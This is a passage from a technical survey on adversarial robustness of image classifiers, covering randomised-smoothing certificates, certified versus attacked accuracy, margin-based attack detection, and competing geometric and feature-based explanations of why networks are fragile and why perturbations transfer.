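*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) lists extreme-value estimation among methods with statistical guarantees, which it defines as claims with a stated margin of error. CLEVER uses extreme-value estimation but doesn't meet this definition, because its fit produces only a single best estimate with no margin of error. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues put into its standard form in 2019, does meet it.

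The method turns any base classifier into a smoothed one. To classify an image, it runs the base classifier on many copies of the image, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every pixel, and returns the most common label. Moving the image a little changes the distribution of noisy copies only a little, so the share of copies given each label can't change suddenly, however jagged the base classifier's boundary is.

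Let $p$ be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label, and suppose an attacker shifts the image by a distance $\rho$. Many differently shaped regions could contain a share $p$ of the noisy copies. The shape that loses the most when the image moves is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. That boundary must lie $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the image, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. After the shift, the label's share is still at least

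$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\rho}{\sigma}\right),$$

which is above one half as long as

$$\rho < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.33$, or about 1.16. This is the margin certificate again, with $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ as the margin and $1/\sigma$ as the Lipschitz constant. Because $\sigma$ determines this constant in advance, finding the network's steepest slope is unnecessary.

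Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, but one can estimate a lower bound, at a chosen confidence, by counting the labels the network gives to noisy copies. If all of 1,000 copies get the same label, then $p$ is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified radius for $\sigma = 0.5$ is 1.23. If all of 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius is 1.91. There is a 0.1% chance that an unlucky draw of noise produces too large a radius, so over 10,000 images, up to about ten certificates could be wrong.

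The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the base network. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a length of about 28, so the vote depends on how the base network labels points far from the image. The base network's boundary could still be 0.01 away in some direction, because random noise rarely points in the directions where the boundary is close.

More noise makes a given radius easier to certify but the images harder to classify. To certify a radius of 0.5, the winning label needs 97.7% of the vote when $\sigma = 0.25$ and 84.1% when $\sigma = 0.5$. According to Zhang and colleagues, the method is also too slow for real-time use because each prediction takes hundreds to thousands of runs of the network.

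### Certified accuracy beside attacked accuracy

The narrower CIFAR-10 network in Kaulen's 2026 benchmark has a certified accuracy (the share of inputs it classifies correctly with a certificate) of 66.0% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255. The record network in Bunzel's survey had 75.28% accuracy under attack at the larger budget of 8/255, so its accuracy should be at least that high at 2/255.

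Of the difference of at least nine points, up to 6.6 could come from proofs that the solver didn't finish. The rest comes from the networks themselves, since the certified one would score lower at 2/255 even if every undecided image turned out to be robust. Its training made proofs easier but probably made it less accurate. The attacked network's figure is only an upper bound, so the comparison also slightly favours that network.

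### Rejecting what the network can't certify

Zhang and colleagues use the margin certificate to detect attacks instead of resisting them. If a perturbation of length at most $\epsilon$ moves an image across the boundary, the altered image is within $\epsilon$ of the boundary, so its margin is at most $L\epsilon$. A detector that rejects every input with a margin of at most $L\epsilon$ will therefore catch every successful perturbation of length at most $\epsilon$.

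The argument is sound, but the detector rejects exactly the inputs that lack a certificate at $\epsilon$. If the bound on $L$ is loose, most of the rejected inputs will be harmless. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, and for standard networks they replace the bound with a local estimate. They compare the input with a slightly altered copy and, in one version, also use an average of nearby margins.

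With a local estimate, the guarantee holds only for inputs where the estimate is high enough. On a CIFAR-10 network, the detectors rejected every adversarial image in the tests, and the guarantee covered 62% to 82% of them. Using the highest of several estimates raised coverage by up to 34.8 percentage points but caused the detectors to reject more harmless images. These percentages are for adversarial images produced by particular attacks, and a different attack could find more images that the guarantee does not cover.

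The share of unaltered images rejected depends heavily on the budget and the network. On ImageNet with a budget of 0.1, one detector caught every attack on a vision transformer and rejected 3.6% of unaltered images, while the strongest earlier detector in the comparison caught 89.5% of attacks and rejected 11.2% of unaltered images. On the CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 0.5, a detector rejected 93.6% of unaltered images, which is too many for it to be useful. Adversarial training reduced this to 32.2%, as expected if such training increases the margin relative to the slope.

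### Confidence without stability

Asante and colleagues prove that a confident answer need not be a safe one, so confidence alone gives no guarantee, even though it takes no extra work to compute. For any margin, any small loss and any Lipschitz constant, however large, there is a classifier with at least that margin and at most that loss at some input, and at least that Lipschitz constant near the input.

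This is weaker than it sounds, because scaling up an affine classifier's logits produces all three without moving the boundary. The boundary can be close only if the constant is large relative to the margin. For example, if one class's logit leads by 10, softmax gives that class a probability of 99.995%, but the boundary is only 0.001 away if the lead shrinks by 10,000 per unit of distance. The theorem shows that such classifiers exist, but it doesn't establish how often training produces them.

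Asante and colleagues choose images for adversarial training by how fast the logits change between an image and a harmlessly altered copy. They prove that this rate never exceeds the local Lipschitz constant if the copy lies within the neighbourhood. A high rate therefore guarantees that the network is steep somewhere nearby, but the network may still be steep in other directions when the rate is low.

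### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate is stated in one norm, but it can also imply a guarantee in another. An $\ell_2$ radius of 1.16 on a CIFAR-10 image covers any change of up to about 5 brightness levels per color value, since $1.16/\sqrt{3072}$ is about 5/255. On an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius covers less than one level. Shifting a detailed picture sideways by a single pixel can produce a perturbation much longer than this radius, although a person would hardly notice the shift.

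A certificate also applies only around the input for which it was computed. If a Lipschitz constant is valid everywhere, it is easy to compute a radius for a new image, but that radius depends on the margin at that image, which may be tiny. Certified accuracy on a test set therefore doesn't guarantee the same certified accuracy on photographs from a different camera or of unfamiliar objects.

A certificate guarantees that small changes to an image won't alter the network's answer, but that answer may be wrong. A network that labels every image "cat" has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so its certified radius is unlimited even around a picture of a dog. Certified accuracy excludes such errors by counting only correct answers, but measuring it requires the correct labels, which are usually not known for new images in use.

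## Does geometry explain why networks are fragile?

Attacks and certificates locate the decision boundary near an image, and curvature measurements describe its shape. They don't explain why training put the boundary there or which patterns in the image the network relies on. Suppose the shortest perturbation that changes an answer makes the whole image slightly brighter. The network is then sensitive to brightness, but the same boundary could have at least two causes. Brightness may differ between the classes, in which case the network has learned a real difference that people don't notice. Or every training image may have had the same brightness, so nothing in training stopped the network from reacting to it arbitrarily.

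### A tilted boundary

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, rejected the linear explanation. When an image is enlarged, the perturbation and the image both gain pixels, so they saw no reason for a classifier to become more fragile. They compared MNIST 3s and 7s at their original size with copies enlarged to 200 by 200 pixels, and a linear classifier was no more fragile on the larger images.

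Their own explanation is that images occupy a thin sheet of pixel space and the decision boundary can tilt until it lies almost along that sheet. Suppose all the data lie on a horizontal line, with one class at $+1$ and the other at $-1$. A vertical boundary through zero is at distance 1 from both. If it tilts by an angle $\theta$, the distance falls to $\cos\theta$, which is 0.71 at 45 degrees and 0.017 at 89 degrees. The boundary still classifies every point correctly, but at 89 degrees the shortest perturbation that crosses it is almost perpendicular to the data line.

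Tanay and Griffin tested this on linear classifiers for 3s and 7s by varying the penalty on large weights. With a weak penalty, the boundary tilted along directions in which the digits hardly vary, and the perturbations looked like noise. With a strong penalty, the boundary moved towards the midpoint between the average 3 and the average 7, and the perturbations began to look like one digit changing into the other. They concluded that this fragility is a form of overfitting.

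Training can leave a network sensitive to input changes perpendicular to the training data, because nothing in the data corrects that sensitivity. In a linear model, each training image changes the weights only along the image itself, so any part of the initial random weights that is perpendicular to all the images stays as it was unless a penalty shrinks it. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved a similar result for two-layer ReLU networks whose training data lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Gradient training leaves these networks with large gradients perpendicular to the data, and smaller initial weights or a weight penalty make them more robust.

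The main difficulty is that deep image classifiers remain fragile even though their designers routinely use weight penalties. A tilt along a direction of low variation is also not necessarily overfitting, because that direction may help distinguish the classes.

### Predictive features that people don't use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks are usually fragile because they rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that really predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. Training a network only for accuracy does not penalize it for using them.

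To test this, they took CIFAR-10 images and chose a new class for each at random. They perturbed each image by at most 0.5 in $\ell_2$ norm until an ordinary network classified it as the new class, then relabelled it with that class. A person would consider about 90% of the new labels wrong. They trained a fresh network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by guessing.

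In a stricter version, the new class was always the next one in the list, so a network that learned from the visible objects would have consistently chosen the wrong class and scored close to zero on the unaltered images. The fresh network scored 43.7%. On a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes, networks trained on the two versions scored 87.9% and 64.4%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also help to classify ordinary images.

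A calculation shows why such patterns bring the boundary close. Suppose one measurement averages $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A second, independent measurement averages $+0.01$ and $-0.01$, with a standard deviation of 0.001. If both follow bell curves, the first alone gives 84% accuracy and the second alone nearly 100%. The most accurate linear classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 10,000. Its boundary is about 0.01 from a typical input and is as tilted as Tanay and Griffin's, but here the tilt makes the classifier more accurate.

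Two responses from 2019 limit the conclusion. Gabriel Goh found that the random relabelling had left some robust features predictive of the new labels, enough for 23.5% accuracy on their own. The same check gave 6.8% for the next-class version, which is below chance, so that version's 43.7% accuracy is the more convincing result. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fooled one network but didn't fool others, and a new network learned nothing useful from them. Some adversarial perturbations are therefore flaws of a particular network, and the relabelling experiment doesn't establish what share of all perturbations are of this kind.

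### The dimpled manifold

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes that training first pulls the boundary close to the whole thin sheet of images, because this is easier than forming a boundary that runs between the classes. Training then pushes shallow dimples into the boundary, so that it passes just above the images of one class and just below those of the other. In this model, the network has to become confident over the tiny distance between the boundary and the images, which makes its gradients steep in directions perpendicular to the sheet.

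The experiment used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them, to approximate the sheet. Attacks were restricted to directions either along the sheet or perpendicular to it. Perpendicular perturbations were about as short as unrestricted ones, while perturbations along the sheet had to be much longer to succeed.

The same pattern would appear even if the boundary had no special relationship to the sheet. By the $\sqrt{d/m}$ rule for random subspaces, an attack restricted to 30 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions needs a perturbation about ten times as long as an unrestricted attack does, while an attack restricted to the other 3,042 needs one that is barely longer. The experiment therefore supports the model only if perturbations along the sheet are longer than this rule predicts. Some evidence suggests they would be. Fawzi and colleagues found that differences between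 images lie mostly outside a network's most sensitive directions, more so than random vectors do. But the relabelling experiment counts against the strictest version of the model, in which ordinary images carry no information in the directions that attacks use.

### High dimensions and small error rates

A third approach attributes fragility to the data distribution and applies to any imperfect classifier. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The networks made no errors on millions of random points, yet an attack that stayed on the spheres found errors close to typical points.

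The explanation is that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies near any region that covers a noticeable share of it. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a share $\mu$ of a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. The errors are furthest from a typical point when they form a single round cap, and even then the distance is only about

$$\frac{-\Phi^{-1}(\mu)}{\sqrt{d}} .$$

In 500 dimensions, with an error rate of 1%, this distance is 0.10, while two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only about doubles it, to 0.21.

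The concentration argument is sound for spheres, but photographs may not be spread out this way. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated the effect for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found it too weak to explain how fragile actual networks are. Adversarial training greatly increases robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 while slightly increasing the ordinary error rate, even though the data stay the same. A limit that depends only on the data and the error rate can't explain that difference in robustness.

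### Features in superposition

Other researchers look for the cause inside the network. They define a feature as a pattern that a layer represents as a direction in the space of its activations. A layer with $n$ activations has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions. Under the superposition hypothesis, networks store many more than $n$ features in a layer by letting their directions overlap, which works because most features are absent from most inputs. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that some overlap is unavoidable in common designs. An ImageNet ResNet-18 computes 1,000 class logits from 512 activations, and the language model Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 possible next tokens from 4,096.

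The cost of overlap is interference. If feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and direction $v_i$ of length 1, a layer that reads out feature $j$ gets

$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

Suppose 100 other features each overlap with $j$ by 0.1. If an ordinary input activates three of them at strength 1, the interference is 0.3, and the network can remove it by subtracting 0.3 from every reading. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) notes that this correction works only while the total interference stays bounded. An attack that activates all 100 features at strength 0.05 adds 0.5, which is more than the correction removes, even though no single feature has changed much. The linear explanation adds up many small pixel changes in the same way.

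Experiments on toy models in 2022 showed that interference makes adversarial attacks possible. A later paper reports that changing the amount of superposition in toy models changes their robustness, and that adversarial training reduces superposition in toy models and in a ResNet-18. In the ResNet-18, the researchers changed robustness and measured the effect on superposition. Adversarial training also changes which features a network learns, so the drop in superposition could be a side effect of that change.

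Superposition can't be necessary for fragility. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to distinguish 3s from 7s. It had one output and no hidden layer, so it had nothing to superpose, but FGSM still raised its error rate to 99%.

### Why perturbations transfer

A perturbation made for one network often fools another with a different design. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute this to the directions of the networks' decision boundaries. The normals to a network's boundary near different images are strongly correlated and span a low-dimensional subspace, and the subspaces of different networks are aligned. A step that crosses one network's boundary therefore tends to cross the other's. This describes how perturbations transfer, but not why separately trained networks end up with similar normals.

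Non-robust features could explain why perturbations transfer, since networks trained on the same data can learn the same predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with perturbations made on a ResNet-50. Other architectures that learned more from the relabelled images were also easier to fool with the transferred perturbations. Nakkiran's perturbations are consistent with this explanation too, because they did not transfer and a new network learned nothing from them.

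The other explanations need an extra assumption to account for transfer. If a boundary's tilt came only from leftover initial weights, two networks with different random weights would have boundaries that tilt in unrelated directions. The tilts would match only if both networks followed a pattern in the shared data. The dimpled manifold also needs something to lead both networks to the same directions, because thousands are perpendicular to the sheet. Concentration guarantees that each network has errors nearby, but not that the errors coincide. Superposition predicts transfer if similar training produces similar overlaps between features, as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* proposes.

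### Measuring an input change by its effect

Pixel norms take no account of the network. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, instead measure a change to the input by how much it changes the output probabilities. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a small perturbation $r$, it is approximately

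$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, r^\top G\, r, \qquad G = \sum_k p_k\, g_k g_k^\top,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ and $g_k$ is the gradient of the loss when $k$ is taken as the correct label. The matrix $G$ is the Fisher information metric.

The perturbation of a given $\ell_2$ length with the greatest effect points along the eigenvector of $G$ with the largest eigenvalue. The one-step spectral attack moves in this direction, or the opposite one if that raises the loss. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $G$ has more than 22 billion entries, so the attack never constructs the full matrix. It approximates the eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by $G$, which requires only the gradients $g_k$. Sampling classes instead of summing over all 1,000 cut the time on ImageNet from 47.8 to 3.2 seconds.

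Zhao and colleagues treat a larger eigenvalue as a sign of greater vulnerability, but the eigenvalue depends on the scale of the logits. With two classes, $G$ has only one non-zero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector points along the ordinary gradient, so the attack is the same as an $\ell_2$ gradient step. If the logits are affine, this eigenvalue equals the curvature of the loss in that direction. Rescaling the logits changes this curvature without moving the decision boundary.

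### Leaves and the two-step attack

*Canonical foliations of neural networks* (Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel, 2022) builds on this attack. At every input, some directions leave the output probabilities unchanged to first order. Under suitable conditions, these directions join up into surfaces called leaves, and moving along a leaf doesn't change the output. The division of the whole input space into leaves is called a foliation. With two classes, the decision boundary is the leaf where both probabilities are one half. An affine classifier has flat, parallel leaves. With ten classes and 784-pixel inputs, a leaf has at least 775 dimensions.

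An efficient attack should cross the leaves at right angles. If the leaves are curved, the perpendicular direction changes along the way, and a single straight step stops being perpendicular to them. The two-step spectral attack therefore uses part of its budget to move in the one-step attack's direction, recomputes $G$ at the new point, and uses the rest to move along the new eigenvector.

Tron and colleagues first tried this on a network with two inputs and eight hidden units that had learned the XOR function, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They attacked 5,000 random points and used 60% of the budget for the first step. The second step raised the share of fooled points by at most about half a percentage point over the whole square, and by almost one point near the centre, where the leaves curve most. The two-step attack also did better on MNIST with a small convolutional network,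 though the advantage was slight at small budgets, larger at intermediate ones and unreliable at very large ones.

Tron and colleagues conclude that the curvature of the foliation is important for robustness. The larger gain near the centre of the square gives this some support, because the theory predicted it. But their attack also computes a second gradient, and DeepFool and PGD improve on single-step attacks by computing further gradients, without any Fisher metric. Tron and colleagues compared their attack only with the one-step version. A two-step attack with ordinary gradients would show whether the foliation adds anything.

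The experiments also don't test the theory's main formula, which corrects the second step with the Riemann curvature tensor, a measure of bending within a surface. In the XOR network, the paths across the leaves are curves, and this tensor is always zero on a curve. The researchers instead measured how fast the curve turns in ordinary space, and their attack recomputed $G$. A better attack confirms that the gradient changes direction along the path, which many theories would predict.

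### A measure-geometric theory

In *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, Huang (2026) tries to put distances, attacks and transfer into one framework. In this framework, the data lie on a smooth $m$-dimensional surface, and each point has an "escape energy", the smallest change that takes it to the boundary by an allowed route. If the attacker may make any change and measures it with a norm, the escape energy is the distance to the boundary. An ideal attack with budget $\delta$ could fool the model on the share of data with an escape energy of at most $\delta$.

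The theory divides the data into regular pieces and describes how this share grows. Within one piece, raising the budget from $\delta$ to $\delta + t$ makes an additional share vulnerable that is proportional, up to constant factors, to

$$t^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{m-d}{\beta}.$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the set from which the newly vulnerable region spreads, and $\beta$ describes how the escape energy rises with distance from that set. In the ordinary case, $d = m-1$ and $\beta = 1$, so $\gamma = 1$. Doubling a small increase in budget then doubles the newly vulnerable share. With $\gamma = 3$, the same doubling would multiply the share by eight.

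This law is less informative than it looks. The vulnerable share never falls as the budget grows, and a curve that never falls has a finite slope at almost every point. Huang states the law for almost every budget, so exponents below 1 can occur only at exceptional budgets, and an exponent above 1 means the slope is zero at that budget. Wherever data become vulnerable at a steady rate, $\gamma$ is 1 and the law only establishes that the curve has a slope.

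In the $\ell_2$ case, a small attack step reduces the remaining distance to the decision boundary by the step's length times the cosine of its angle to the best direction, so a step at 60 degrees reduces it by half the step's length. This describes gradient masking well, since a masked gradient points in a direction with a small cosine. It also explains why the strongest attack on one network need not transfer best, because a direction with a large cosine on the first network may have a small one on the second. However, using the formula requires the true distance, which nobody can compute for most large networks.

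A further theorem limits how quickly attack paths from neighbouring images split into groups that follow different directions. Much of this result follows directly from an assumed bound on the rate at which paths cross from one group to another. The theory comes with no experiments, and it doesn't establish whether trained networks have the regular pieces it requires. It provides carefully defined terms for describing fragility, but it doesn't show that training produces fragility.

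### The cost of following the true classes

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, ask how robust any classifier could be, whatever its design. They start with a result that holds for every two-class classifier and every data distribution. Let $E_0$ be the classifier's ordinary error rate minus the lowest possible one, and let $E_r$ be its error rate under the worst $\ell_2$ perturbations of size $r$, minus the same lowest rate. Let $B_r$ be the share of inputs that have a differently labelled point within distance $r$. Then

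$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_0 + B_r) \;\leq\; E_r \;\leq\; E_0 + B_r .$$

This also applies to trained networks. It shows that nearness to the decision boundary and ordinary mistakes together account for the damage, but it doesn't explain why the boundary is near.

For a particular class of problems, the rest of the theory does give a reason. Suppose the more likely class switches over a stretch of width $h$. A classifier can ignore the stretch and make extra mistakes there, or it can follow the switch and create a boundary, which makes inputs within $r$ of that boundary vulnerable. If the true class probability moves away from one half in proportion to the distance from the switch raised to the power $\beta$, the loss from ignoring the stretch is about $h^{\beta+1}$ and the loss from following it is about $r$. The two are equal at $h = r^{1/(\beta+1)}$. With $\beta = 1$ and $r = 0.01$, a robust classifier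 should smooth over details up to about 0.1 wide, ten times the size of the perturbation.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the best achievable worst-case value of $E_r$ has two parts. One shrinks as the number of training examples grows, at a rate that depends on an average of smoothness across all directions. The other depends on the roughest direction and remains even if the classifier's designer knows the true probabilities. Accuracy and robustness can also conflict. In one example, a classifier that learns at the best ordinary rate has a worse adversarial rate by a factor of $n^{1/24}$, where $n$ is the number of examples. Constants aside, that factor is only 1.8 for a million examples.

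These rates are of little use for understanding image networks, because the theory assumes that data occur throughout the cube of possible inputs, while photographs fill a tiny part of it. In the theory, 50,000 examples reduce the statistical term by less than 1% when the dimension is 3,072 and both smoothness and $\alpha$, the exponent that describes how rare ambiguous inputs are, equal 1. Real networks learn far faster, so they must use structure that the theory leaves out. The permanent term is also a poor explanation for most adversarial images, because people can still see the original class in them, which means that the true class has not changed nearby.

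The researchers tested their classifier on simulated data with one or two inputs and on 569 breast cancer cases with three measurements each. On the cancer data, its average error over all attack sizes was 6.4%, compared with 6.8% for a PGD-trained network. They leave open whether their measure of nearness to the boundary helps explain why neural networks are more sensitive in some directions than others.

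### What attacks can refute

Researchers who test robustness with attacks can reasonably ask what a geometric explanation adds if it predicts nothing that an attack could contradict. Better measurements have overturned several geometric claims, including the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny, isolated pockets and Papernot and colleagues' estimate of how far defensive distillation moved the decision boundary.

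Attacks can also test claims about what makes networks fragile. Ilyas and colleagues used an attack to create their training data, and it would have counted against their account if the new network trained on that data had scored no better than chance. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* similarly tests its hypothesis in toy models, where reducing superposition could have left robustness unchanged. A comparable test in a large network would reduce superposition directly, without adversarial training, and then measure the distance to the decision boundary with several strong attacks.
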